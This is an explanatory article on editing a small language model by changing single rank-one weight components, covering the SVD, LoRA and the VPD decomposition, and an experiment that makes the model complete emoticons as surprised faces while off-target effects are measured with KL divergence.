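# Editing Language Models by Changing Single Weight Components, and the Off-Target Effects of Such Edits

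## Weight matrices, rank-one components and what an edit changes

Model editing means changing what a trained language model does by altering some of its weights, the numbers learned in training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it computes those probabilities largely by multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. It uses the same matrices for every prediction, so even a narrow edit, such as changing the continuation after one kind of phrase, alters weights that much unrelated behaviour also depends on. Any change in behaviour beyond the one the editor wanted is an off-target effect.

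One way to try to keep an edit narrow is to write a weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices and change only one of them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), using a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, far smaller than the systems people use every day. The obvious alternative is LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute and also adds a simple matrix to the existing weights. A little linear algebra shows why the two methods are similar.

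### The residual stream and the matrices around it

The model is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It turns each token into a vector (the token's embedding), passes that vector through a stack of layers, and converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the vector passed from layer to layer the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

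In the Goodfire model, the residual stream has 768 entries at each token position. The individual entries have no special status because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. So the useful unit is a direction in the space, and the dot product measures how much of that direction a vector contains.

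Each layer has an attention half and an MLP half. The attention half moves information between token positions and uses four matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine which earlier positions each position draws on. The value matrix W_V extracts the information to move, and the output matrix W_O maps the result back into the residual stream. Attention runs in several parallel heads (six here, with 128 dimensions each), but one can treat W_V or W_Q as a single matrix covering all the heads, so a simple piece of it may span several heads. The MLP works on one position at a time. An "up" matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and a "down" matrix brings the result back to 768. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed these 24 matrices, six in each of four layers.

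Only W_O and the MLP down matrix write directly to the residual stream, so they are the easiest places to make an edit that pushes the model towards a particular token. A rank-one component of the down matrix reads a pattern over the 3,072 neurons and writes a direction in the 768-dimensional stream, whereas a component of the up matrix reads a direction in the stream and writes a pattern over the neurons.

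The reason is the unembedding matrix, the last one in the model. It holds one vector, called the unembedding direction, for each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding direction with the final residual stream. Adding a positive multiple of that direction to the final stream raises the token's score, along with the score of any token whose unembedding direction points partly the same way. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, so no token can gain probability without others losing it. The model also rescales the residual stream according to its overall size before each half-layer takes it as input, so a large addition in one direction shrinks everything else a little. Elhage and colleagues mostly set this step aside because, up to a variable scaling factor, it can be folded into the neighbouring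 matrices. This simplification is reasonable for explaining the structure but less safe for predicting what a large edit will do.

### A matrix as a sum of parts

Take two vectors u and v and form the matrix u vᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u times the j-th entry of v. Every column is a multiple of u and every row a multiple of v. This is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind other than zero. Multiplying an input x by it gives

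(u vᵀ)x = u (v·x).

The dot product v·x is a single number, and the part's output is u multiplied by that number. So v is the read direction, which determines how strongly each input activates the part, and u is the write direction, which determines what the part adds to the matrix's output. If x is at right angles to v, the part adds nothing.

Any weight matrix W is a sum of rank-one components, W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, and its output is the sum of their outputs: Wx = u₁(v₁·x) + u₂(v₂·x) + …. The rank of W is the smallest number of components needed.

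A two-by-two example shows everything that matters. Let W have rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). One way to split it is

- part A, with write direction (3, 4) and read direction (1, 0), which is the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0);
- part B, with write direction (0, 5) and read direction (0, 1), which is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 5).

For the input x = (2, 1), part A reads 2 and writes 2 × (3, 4) = (6, 8). Part B reads 1 and writes (0, 5). The sum is (6, 13), which equals Wx.

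But this is not the only possible split. *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues, 2016) gives the general reason. Let the write directions be the columns of a matrix A and the read directions be the columns of a matrix B, so that W = ABᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, W also equals (AM)(M⁻¹Bᵀ), so the same matrix can be built from different parts. A unique split requires further constraints on the parts.

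The classical way to split W requires all the read directions to be at right angles to one another, and all the write directions too. This gives the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes W as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The vectors uᵢ and vᵢ have length one, and the singular values σᵢ are positive and, by convention, in descending order. The vᵢ are called the right singular vectors and the uᵢ the left singular vectors. When the singular values all differ, the parts are unique. In the example, the right singular vectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the two parts are the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5) and the matrix with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). These also add up to W, but neither is the same as part A or part B.

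Parameter decomposition produces different parts because it trains them so that the model needs only a few on any one input. Bushnaq and colleagues call each learned part a subcomponent. They allow more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, because a network may store more features than it has dimensions (superposition). For example, the two-by-two toy matrix W is also the sum of three parts: one that writes (3, 0) and reads (1, 0), one that writes (0, 1) and reads (0, 1), and one that writes (0, 4) and reads (1, 1). The three read directions can't all be at right angles to each other because they lie in a plane.

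Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent's read and write directions its right and left singular vectors. This is correct because the SVD of u vᵀ has a single term, made of u and v scaled to length one, with singular value ‖u‖‖v‖ (the product of their lengths). However, these vectors are generally not singular vectors of the matrix W that contains the subcomponent. For example, (1, 0) is a right singular vector of part A but not of W. Running a standard SVD on a weight matrix will therefore usually not recover the learned subcomponents.

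The learned subcomponents add up only approximately to the original weights, so the paper defines a remainder, Δ = W − (the sum of the subcomponents), to make the total exact. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes the pieces as adding up to the original weights. The remainder doesn't prevent editing, because one can subtract u vᵀ from W whether or not the other parts add up exactly.

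### Three edits to one part

A component here means any rank-one part that can be edited on its own, whichever decomposition it came from. There are three simple ways to edit one: replace its write direction u with another vector u′, multiply the whole component by a number m, or delete it. The following shows what each edit does to part A of the example, where ΔW is the change in the weight matrix.

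| Edit to part A | ΔW | Output for (2, 1) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (6, 13) | (0, 5) |
| Replace u with u′ = (5, 0) | (u′ − u)vᵀ | (10, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Rescale by m = ½ | (m − 1)u vᵀ | (3, 9) | (0, 5) |
| Delete | −u vᵀ | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |

Deletion is rescaling with m = 0. Values of m above 1 amplify the part, and negative values reverse the direction of its output. All three edits leave v unchanged, and each changes the matrix's output by a fixed vector times v·x. This explains the last column of the table, because the input (0, 1) is at right angles to v, so none of the edits to part A can change the output for it. Each edit would change the output for (0.5, 1) a quarter as much as it does for (2, 1).

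The weight change is permanent, and the model uses the same W at every position of every text. Only v·x confines the effect to some inputs, and it does so only to the extent that the read direction is selective. The effect also depends on the choice of decomposition. Deleting part A leaves the output for (0, 1) unchanged, but deleting the larger of the two SVD parts would change it from (0, 5) to (−1.5, 0.5). The better decomposition depends on which inputs the editor wants to leave unchanged, and that can't be determined from the matrix alone. These formulas are exact only at the output of the edited matrix, because later layers transform the change nonlinearly before it reaches the token scores.

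Doubling u and halving v leaves u vᵀ unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both. Sidiropoulos and colleagues call this scaling ambiguity "usually inconsequential", which is true for deleting or rescaling a component but not for replacing u. The new vector u′ is multiplied by v·x, so if v is twice as long, the edit is twice as strong, and if v·x is negative on the inputs of interest, the edit pushes the output away from u′. An editor therefore has to check the size and sign of v·x before replacing u.

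Bushnaq and colleagues measure a subcomponent's activation on an input x as ‖u‖(v·x). This value doesn't change if u is scaled up and v is scaled down by the same factor, so it can be compared across subcomponents. A large activation may still have little effect on the prediction, because later parts of the network can suppress it.

### LoRA, and how to measure a change in behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of the behaviour one wants. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much smaller version called low-rank adaptation. They freeze the original matrix W₀, which has d rows and k columns, and train only an added matrix

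ΔW = BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the model begins training with its behaviour unchanged. They also multiply the added output by a constant, α/r, which saves some retuning when r changes. After training one can add BA into W₀ and store the sum, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before.

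A rank-r LoRA trains r(d + k) numbers for each d × k matrix. The MLP down matrix in the Goodfire model has 768 × 3,072 weights, about 2.36 million, and a rank-one LoRA on it trains 3,840 numbers. Adding a rank-one LoRA to each of the 24 matrices trains 55,296 numbers in total. Replacing the write direction of one component of the down matrix means choosing 768 numbers, and rescaling a component means choosing one number.

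When r = 1, BA is a column times a row, which is again a rank-one matrix u vᵀ. Replacing a component's write direction changes the weights by (u′ − u)vᵀ, which has the same form, so a rank-one LoRA could in principle have learned any such edit. But LoRA learns both directions from examples of the task, while a component edit takes its read direction from a decomposition computed beforehand, usually with no particular edit in mind. The edit therefore depends heavily on the decomposition. If v cleanly detects the right inputs, the editor already has a read direction that LoRA would have to learn from data. Otherwise, no choice of u′ will fix the problem.

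Two measures of behaviour are standard for comparing the methods. One is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the positions in a real text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats. A perfect predictor would score zero, and pure guessing, with probability spread evenly over 50,277 tokens, scores about 10.83. The unedited Goodfire model scores 2.71 on held-out text, the same as if it gave the correct token a probability of about 7 per cent every time.

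Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two models and can be computed without knowing the correct answer. If the original model gives token t the probability P(t) and the edited model gives it Q(t), the divergence at that position is the sum over all tokens of P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)), also in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

An edit can change a model's predictions without changing its cross-entropy. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an edit changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the third token comes next, cross-entropy is 2.30 nats both before and after the edit, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.10. KL divergence is therefore the more sensitive measure of off-target effects, since it detects any shift in the predictions, including shifts that do not harm accuracy.

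However, KL divergence doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, and an edit is supposed to cause a large divergence on its target tokens. Measuring off-target effects therefore requires choosing which tokens the edit should leave unchanged and averaging the divergence over those. This average can hide large changes on a few tokens. An edit that shifts one token in a thousand by 5 nats and leaves the rest unchanged averages 0.005 nats, the same as an edit that shifts every token by that small amount.

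## How components fit for editing are found

The SVD is the way to get components that takes the least compute, because a standard routine computes it from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. In 2022 two interpretability researchers used it on GPT-2, a family of language models from OpenAI. They took the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream, multiplied each one by the unembedding matrix, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. They did this for the up and down matrices of the MLPs and for the product of each attention head's value and output matrices. In the later layers of the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, many of the lists had an obvious theme. One attention head had separate vectors for fire, ice and animals. The list for the vector with the largest singular value usually contained only very common or very rare tokens. The researchers also spent about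 six hours labelling 960 vectors from the MLP up matrices by hand. The share with a clear theme rose steadily with depth, and most of the vectors in the first few layers were unreadable.

They also edited the model by subtracting single terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from a matrix. Deleting the fire term made "fire" much less likely after a prompt that strongly suggested the word. Deleting other terms of the same matrix had less effect, and deleting the ice term made "fire" more likely. But a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many layers do similar work. The test used a chosen prompt, not a broad sample of ordinary text, so it provides little evidence about off-target effects.

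Researchers still use the SVD. *Beyond Components: Singular Vector-Based Interpretability of Transformer Circuits* splits attention heads and MLPs into perpendicular singular directions and finds separate computations inside a single head. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* recommends the technique for MLP matrices because it needs no extra training and works on the original weights.

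*Beyond Components* and similar work start from parts of a weight matrix that anyone can recompute exactly. This makes the parts attractive to someone editing a model, but they may not match the functions the matrix performs.

### Why perpendicular parts fit superposition badly

Suppose a matrix W takes a two-dimensional input and contains three detectors, each of which reads a different direction and writes to its own output. The rows of W are the read directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are spaced evenly around a circle. For an input along the second direction, W gives (−0.5, 1, −0.5). The second detector responds fully, and the other two pick up some interference because three features share two dimensions. Deleting the first detector changes the output to (0, 1, −0.5) and leaves the second detector's response unchanged.

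The SVD can't find these detectors because W has rank two, so the SVD has only two parts. One valid SVD has a part that reads (1, 0) and writes (1, −0.5, −0.5), and another that reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 0.87, −0.87). An editor who wanted to remove the first detector would probably delete the part that reads (1, 0). For the same input as before, the output would then be (0, 0.75, −0.75). The second detector would lose a quarter of its response, and the interference in the third would grow.

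The two singular values in this example are also equal, so the SVD isn't unique. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained model. But when two singular values are close, a small change in the weights can mix their vectors, and then it makes little sense to interpret either vector alone.

In the Goodfire model, the SVD of an MLP down matrix has at most 768 parts. If the matrix performs more than 768 separate functions, some parts must contribute to several of them. The SVD also ranks its parts by how much they stretch a generic input, without using information about which inputs occur or what later layers do with the output. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their method, VPD (adVersarial Parameter Decomposition), as similar to an SVD that allows more parts and accounts for those later effects. They compared their edit with LoRA, not with an edit to an SVD part, so the case against using the SVD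 for editing rests more on these arguments than on a direct test.

### How VPD trains its parts

VPD builds on two methods from 2025. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) and the aim of splitting a network's weights into parts that sum to the original weights, with as few parts as possible in use on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) then replaced APD's full-sized parts and gradient-based estimates of importance with rank-one parts, a learned importance score and random removals. VPD keeps all three.

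Bushnaq and colleagues gave each MLP up matrix 3,072 subcomponents and each down matrix 3,584. The value and output matrices got 1,024 each, and the query and key matrices 512 each. None of these matrices can have a rank above 768, so the MLP, value and output matrices had more parts than an SVD could provide. The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents don't reproduce. Unlike a subcomponent, it can have any rank, so it could contain a lot of computation. VPD discourages this by penalising the size of Δ and by training the decomposition to work whether or not Δ is present.

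A second network, the **causal importance function**, is trained alongside the subcomponents. At every token position it gives each subcomponent a score g between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged, and a score of 1 means that the model needs it at that position. The network's input at each position is the 27,648 numbers that enter the 24 matrices, and it can also use information from earlier and later tokens. It is a transformer with eight layers and a width of 2,048, which implies about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study. The scores are this network's predictions, so they can be wrong.

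**Masks.** To test the scores, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g = 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If g = 0.2, the mask can be anything from 0.2 to 1, and if g = 0, it can be anything from 0 to 1. The masked matrix is the sum of m u vᵀ over all the subcomponents, plus Δ with a mask of its own, for which g is always 0. VPD runs the model with these masked matrices and measures the KL divergence between its predictions and the original ones. Each token position has its own masks, so during this test the model effectively uses different weights at each position.

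VPD requires the model's output to survive every combination of partial and complete removals that the scores allow. This rules out two kinds of bad decomposition that could pass the simpler test of removing all the unimportant parts at once. In the first, two parts have effects that cancel exactly, so removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output. The second, more extreme kind has one made-up part for every text in the training data, each designed to reproduce the model's output on its own text. Keeping only that part switched on would give perfect predictions, but the parts would form a lookup table with no relation to how the model works.

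**Random and adversarial removals.** There are too many combinations to run, so VPD samples them. For random removals, it draws each r uniformly between 0 and 1. This catches faults that show up on average but easily misses rare, very damaging combinations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition on random removals alone, they could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing. VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the r values to make the KL divergence as large as possible. Restarting this optimisation at each training step would take a lot of compute, so the adversary reuses its r values from the previous batch of text and updates them three times per step.

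**Penalties on importance.** With the masks alone, VPD could set every score to 1 and never remove anything. The minimality penalty prevents this by summing |g|ᵖ over all subcomponents and averaging over token positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A score of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the sum when p = 2 but about 0.16 when p = 0.4, so by the end of training the penalty strongly pushes small scores to zero.

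The frequency penalty encourages splitting subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. Suppose a subcomponent is important at 1,000 positions in a batch, 500 for each job. Splitting it in two wouldn't reduce the minimality penalty, because 500 + 500 is still 1,000. The frequency penalty is proportional to s log₂(1 + s), where s is the sum of |g|ᵖ over the batch. If all the scores are 0 or 1, this expression is 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970, for the single subcomponent and about 8,970 in total for the two separate ones, so splitting reduces the frequency penalty.

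Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents still took part in two unrelated computations, one when v·x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Replacing the write direction of such a subcomponent would push the output towards a token in one context and away from it in the other.

The complete loss is

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ.

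| Term | What it measures | Weight β | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_adversarial | KL divergence under the adversary's removals | 0.5 | Make parts with low scores safe to remove in bad combinations |
| L_stochastic | KL divergence under random removals | 0.5 | Make them safe to remove in typical combinations, and keep early training from stalling |
| L_importance | Sum of \|g\|ᵖ, averaged over positions | 0.0002 | Keep few parts in use at each token |
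| L_frequency | Extra cost for parts in frequent use | 0.0001 | Split up parts that do several jobs |
| L_Δ | Mean square of the entries of Δ | 10,000,000 | Make the subcomponents add up to the original weights |

The last weight looks extremely large only because the entries of Δ are tiny. At the end of training their mean square was 0.0000024, so a typical entry was about 0.0015. Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident that their simplicity penalty, or any of the other terms, is the best choice. They use the rank-one form and the frequency penalty because there is no good general measure yet of how simple a computation is.

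### The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the decomposition on the Pile, the text dataset they had also used to train the model. The run took 400,000 steps, each on 64 sequences of 512 tokens, for a total of about 13 billion tokens. This was a quarter of the number used in the original training, but each step ran the model several times and also ran the much larger importance network. They split the 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these were "alive" at the end, meaning their average causal importance was above one millionth. At a typical token, about 205 had a causal importance above zero.

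| Layer | Subcomponents | Alive | In use per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

In layer 1, only 15 of the query matrix's 512 subcomponents are live, and the key matrix has 48 live ones. Dead subcomponents remain in the sum and may still contain weights, but the importance function almost never rates them as necessary.

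These counts appear to depend little on how many subcomponents the researchers provided. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many, the number alive stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, using a somewhat different definition of "alive" (active at least once per million tokens). By contrast, the number of live parts in transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer with a wide, sparsely active substitute, grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

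Although the number of subcomponents is stable, the subcomponents themselves differ between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues also ran VPD with different random seeds and matched each vector to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, but only 0.28 for whole rank-one subcomponents. Transcoders that were also trained end to end scored slightly lower on single vectors, at 0.35 to 0.44, while transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, reached 0.61 to 0.81. An editor therefore shouldn't assume that a given subcomponent is the only natural unit for its function, since another run might well have split the computation differently.

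How well the decomposed model predicts text depends on which parts stay switched on. The losses below were measured on held-out text, without Δ. "Compute recovered" is the share of its original training that the unmodified model needed to reach the same loss.

| Version of the model | Cross-entropy | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
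| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Scores g used directly as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

When all the subcomponents are on, they reproduce the original model almost exactly. This case is the closest to editing, which changes one part and leaves the rest in place. The lower rows show how far the importance scores can be trusted. Keeping only the parts with scores above zero adds 0.23 nats to the loss, which raises it to the level the original model had reached after about an eighth of its training. The parts with a score of zero must therefore do something useful together, even if each one matters very little. Random masks do better than strict removal, presumably because they leave much of this weak contribution in place.

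Training VPD on those masks would easily have improved the figures in the lower rows. Bushnaq and colleagues chose not to do this, because a decomposition can improve on a fixed set of masks without becoming more faithful to the model. They saw this kind of overfitting in transcoders. They trained some to work alongside one another's errors and others with clean inputs, and the added loss grew by a factor of 3 to 20 when either kind was tested in the other setting. VPD's added loss stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting they tried, although the best transcoders had lower added loss in the setting they were trained for.

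### How much robustness an editor needs

The adversarial results are much worse. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues restarted the adversary from scratch on 128 sequences and made it use the same r values for all of them. It could remove only what the scores allowed. Sharing the r values makes this test more like an edit than the training procedure is, because an edit also applies the same change to every text.

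| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Random guessing could never be more than 10.83 nats from the original model. So after 160 steps, the adversary has found removals that make the model far worse than random guessing. All of them involve parts that the importance function rated as wholly or partly dispensable.

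Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they think a better adversary during training would help. But they argue that complete robustness is the wrong goal, because in a model with superposition, idle parts still contribute a little noise. Suppose 1,000 idle parts each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity, with random signs. The total will typically be around 0.3, which the model can tolerate. If an adversary deletes all the negative contributions, about 500 positive ones remain and the total rises to about 5. This breaks the model without showing that any of those parts was doing useful computation.

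They admit that they have no fully satisfying way to say how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which removals someone would realistically make, and on which texts. For example, if an editor deletes the parts that matter for biology, that set is very unlikely to line up with the noise on unrelated texts the way an adversary's choice would. If it did line up on a few texts, the damage would be limited to those.

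This answer is reasonable for someone who deletes one part, or a few parts chosen for their meaning, but it is a judgement about likely cases, and the adversarial figures rule out a general guarantee. It also covers only edits that shrink or remove parts, because the masks stay between 0 and 1 during training. A low causal importance score therefore doesn't predict what happens when someone amplifies a part, reverses its sign or gives it a new write direction.

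### Choosing a part to edit

A natural way to search the nearly 10,000 live subcomponents for one to edit is to start with examples of text on which each one matters. For each subcomponent, Bushnaq and colleagues collected up to 30 passages where its causal importance was above 0.1, with 20 tokens of context on either side. They chose that threshold because weaker scores are mostly noise. The loss table supports this choice, since dropping every subcomponent with a score below 0.1 raises the loss by only another 0.01 nats. They also recorded how often each subcomponent is important, which tokens it tends to be important on, and what the model tends to predict there.

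Many of the subcomponents are easy to interpret. One value subcomponent in layer 1 responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and a key subcomponent in the same layer responds to the word "it". Others are unsuitable for a narrow edit because changing them would affect almost everything the model does. One query subcomponent in layer 1 is causally important on 96.7 per cent of tokens and a key subcomponent on 99.8 per cent, and the two seem to work together to direct attention to recent tokens.

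To make the collection searchable, Bushnaq and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents. They gave it the passages, the token statistics and the subcomponent's place in the network, and told it to give more weight to causal importance than to raw activation. They also told it that positive and negative activations could reflect two different roles. The labels are useful leads but not always right. Two query subcomponents are active mainly right after the first token of a text, and their labels don't reflect this. In a separate test, a language model had to pick out the one passage in a set that did not activate a given part, with a one in five chance of guessing correctly. With the 0.1 threshold, VPD's parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoders. This suggests that the passages that activate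 a part have something in common, but it doesn't show that a particular label describes it correctly.

An editor can also start from a behaviour and work backwards. After the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues recalculated the importance scores for this one prompt to look for the smallest set of parts that still produced the prediction. They found 14 that were enough when everything else was removed, although the prediction failed when an adversary chose the removals. Two of the 14, both in MLP down matrices, contributed most directly to ">". Deleting one from the full model cut the probability to 0.158, deleting the other cut it to 0.243, and deleting both cut it to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other closing marks such as ")". These two parts therefore seem to help the model choose the right kind of bracket, while the decision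 to close a bracket at all must depend largely on something else. This would have been hard to learn from passages or labels alone.

The last check is to compare a component's causal importance with its raw activation, ‖u‖(v·x). These often disagree because, under superposition, a component's read direction overlaps with many inputs unrelated to its function, so it may be active on a token where its causal importance is zero. Causal importance is the more relevant measure when deleting a component, because it predicts the effect of deletion. If u is instead replaced with u′, raw activation matters more, because the new output may do harm where the old one did none. Even a weak activation may be enough to change the prediction if u′ is long or points along a token's unembedding direction. A good candidate for replacement therefore has strong activation of a consistent sign on the intended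 tokens and activation close to zero everywhere else.

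## Changing what one component writes: the emoticon experiment

Bushnaq and colleagues found subcomponents close to this profile for emoticons, and used one to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The model handles an emoticon as two or more tokens, such as ":" and ")", "X" and "D", or ":", "-" and "(". The first token is the eyes, from which the model predicts what follows. They wanted the model to give "o" a high probability after any eyes without changing its other predictions, so they replaced the write direction of a single subcomponent by hand, without further training.

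### Why a rule about ":" would not work

A rule tied to a single token would affect more than emoticons. Changing the model's vector for ":" could make it predict "o" after a colon, but it would also do so after colons that introduce lists, separate hours from minutes or appear in computer code. The same rule for "=" and "X", which have even more uses, would have the same problem. Swapping the unembedding directions of "o" and ")" would be just as crude, because the model would write "o" wherever it now closes a bracket.

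According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the 24 decomposed matrices hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights. A single vocabulary matrix with 50,277 rows and 768 columns accounts for the other 39 million, so the model apparently uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them. If so, changing the vector for ":" would create a further problem by also changing how readily the model predicts a colon.

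The edit therefore has to act at a point where the model already represents the two uses of ":" differently. The colon in "Ingredients:" and the colon in "see you tomorrow :" start with the same embedding vector. Attention then mixes in information from the preceding text, and the vectors diverge. An edit to a later matrix can use that difference if some component responds to it.

### Six candidates

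In the MLP down matrix of layer 2, Bushnaq and colleagues found several subcomponents that are active on the opening characters of emoticons and have little or no activation elsewhere. This includes the same characters in other contexts. They number the layers from 0, so layer 2 is the third of four. They list six subcomponents, each with a short label:

| Subcomponent | Label |
|---|---|
| 2.mlp.down:1672 | predicts emoticon continuations after colon or equals |
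| 2.mlp.down:2359 | punctuation marks starting an emoticon |
| 2.mlp.down:2623 | emoticon starter tokens predicting the rest of the emoticon |
| 2.mlp.down:3290 | predicts emoticons and smiley faces |
| 2.mlp.down:3327 | promotes emoticon completions after colons or semicolons |
| 2.mlp.down:3382 | predicts emoticon continuations after colon, semicolon, or equals |

They chose 2.mlp.down:2359 and gave no reason for preferring it to the other five. The labels suggest that the six overlap a good deal. The edit leaves the other five unchanged, so at the eyes of an emoticon they presumably still push the model towards ")" and other ordinary endings. The new output of 2359 has to outweigh them.

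### The new write vector

Let u be the write vector of 2359 and v its read vector. Let û be the unembedding direction of "o" divided by its own length, so that û has length one. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced u with −αû, where α is a positive number that sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting the old part u vᵀ from the weight matrix W and adding the new part −αû vᵀ gives

W′ = W − u vᵀ − αû vᵀ = W − (u + αû)vᵀ.

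For an input x, the output of the matrix therefore changes by −(u + αû) times the read activation v·x.

The minus sign is needed because v·x is negative when 2359 is active on an emoticon. A negative activation times a negative write vector adds a positive multiple of û to the residual stream, which raises the score of "o".

The plot captions in Bushnaq and colleagues' paper describe the edit slightly differently, as adding the unembedding vector for "o" to u. The formula subtracts all of u vᵀ, so it replaces u rather than adding to it. Goodfire's summary fits this reading, since it describes the altered subcomponent as directly outputting the unembedding vector for "o".

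A small example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, û = (1, 0), and the old write vector is u = (0, 2). Let α = 3 and let the read activation on an emoticon be −1.5.

| Version | Write vector | Contribution to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 2) | (0, −3) |
| Replace u with −αû, as in the formula | (−3, 0) | (4.5, 0) |
| Replace u with +αû | (3, 0) | (−4.5, 0) |
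| Keep u and add −αû | (−3, 2) | (4.5, −3) |
| Keep u and add +αû | (3, 2) | (−4.5, −3) |

Only the two versions with a minus sign push the model towards "o". One of them, the replacement, also removes the subcomponent's original contribution. If that contribution raised the score of ")", keeping it would make "o" less likely.

Setting α = 0 therefore deletes the subcomponent, so the predictions already differ slightly from the original model's. Increasing α from 0 adds to the model without the subcomponent.

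The value of α also means little by itself, because the push towards "o" is α times the size of v·x, and the length of v is arbitrary. The published examples use α = 3, which does not mean that the edited subcomponent writes three times as strongly as before. The same value could be far too strong or too weak for another subcomponent.

Once the subcomponent is chosen, the target token and one number, α, fully specify the edit. The edit still probably changes most entries of the matrix.

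### What counts as success and what counts as damage

Bushnaq and colleagues measured success as the average probability that the edited model gives to "o" at the positions where 2359 is active. For damage they used two averages of the KL divergence between the original and edited models, taken over different sets of tokens:

- **D_KL,Surrounding** covers the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after each position where 2359 is causally important. They computed it on 50 held-out examples, which makes at most 2,000 tokens.
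- **D_KL,Global** covers tokens sampled from the whole dataset, leaving out those where 2359 is causally important.

The surrounding measure looks for effects on computations close to the edited one. Text around an emoticon is likely to be informal and to contain more punctuation of the same kind, so the read direction has more chances to activate where it shouldn't. Attention in the last layer can also carry the change to tokens after the emoticon, but not to tokens before it, because each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. If the prediction at a token before the emoticon shifts, the read direction must have activated at that token or an earlier one.

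The global measure is computed mostly over text with no emoticons nearby, so it would include a faint response to colons in code or equals signs in equations that never appears in the surrounding measure. The two measures can easily differ, as they did in this experiment.

The success measure is based on the positions where 2359 is causally important, and both damage measures leave those positions out. The subcomponent used to make the edit therefore also defines the edit's target. If 2359 is sometimes causally important on a colon that doesn't begin an emoticon, the edited model would wrongly write "o" there, which would count as a success. If 2359 misses some kind of emoticon, the edited model will complete it in the usual way without lowering the success score. This could well happen with "XD", which begins with a letter, because the label for 2359 mentions only punctuation marks. The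 label may be wrong, but the published measures would not show whether 2359 misses "XD". A better test of the claim that the model now turns all emoticons into surprised faces would use a set of emoticons and ordinary colons that a person had labelled independently.

### The LoRA baselines

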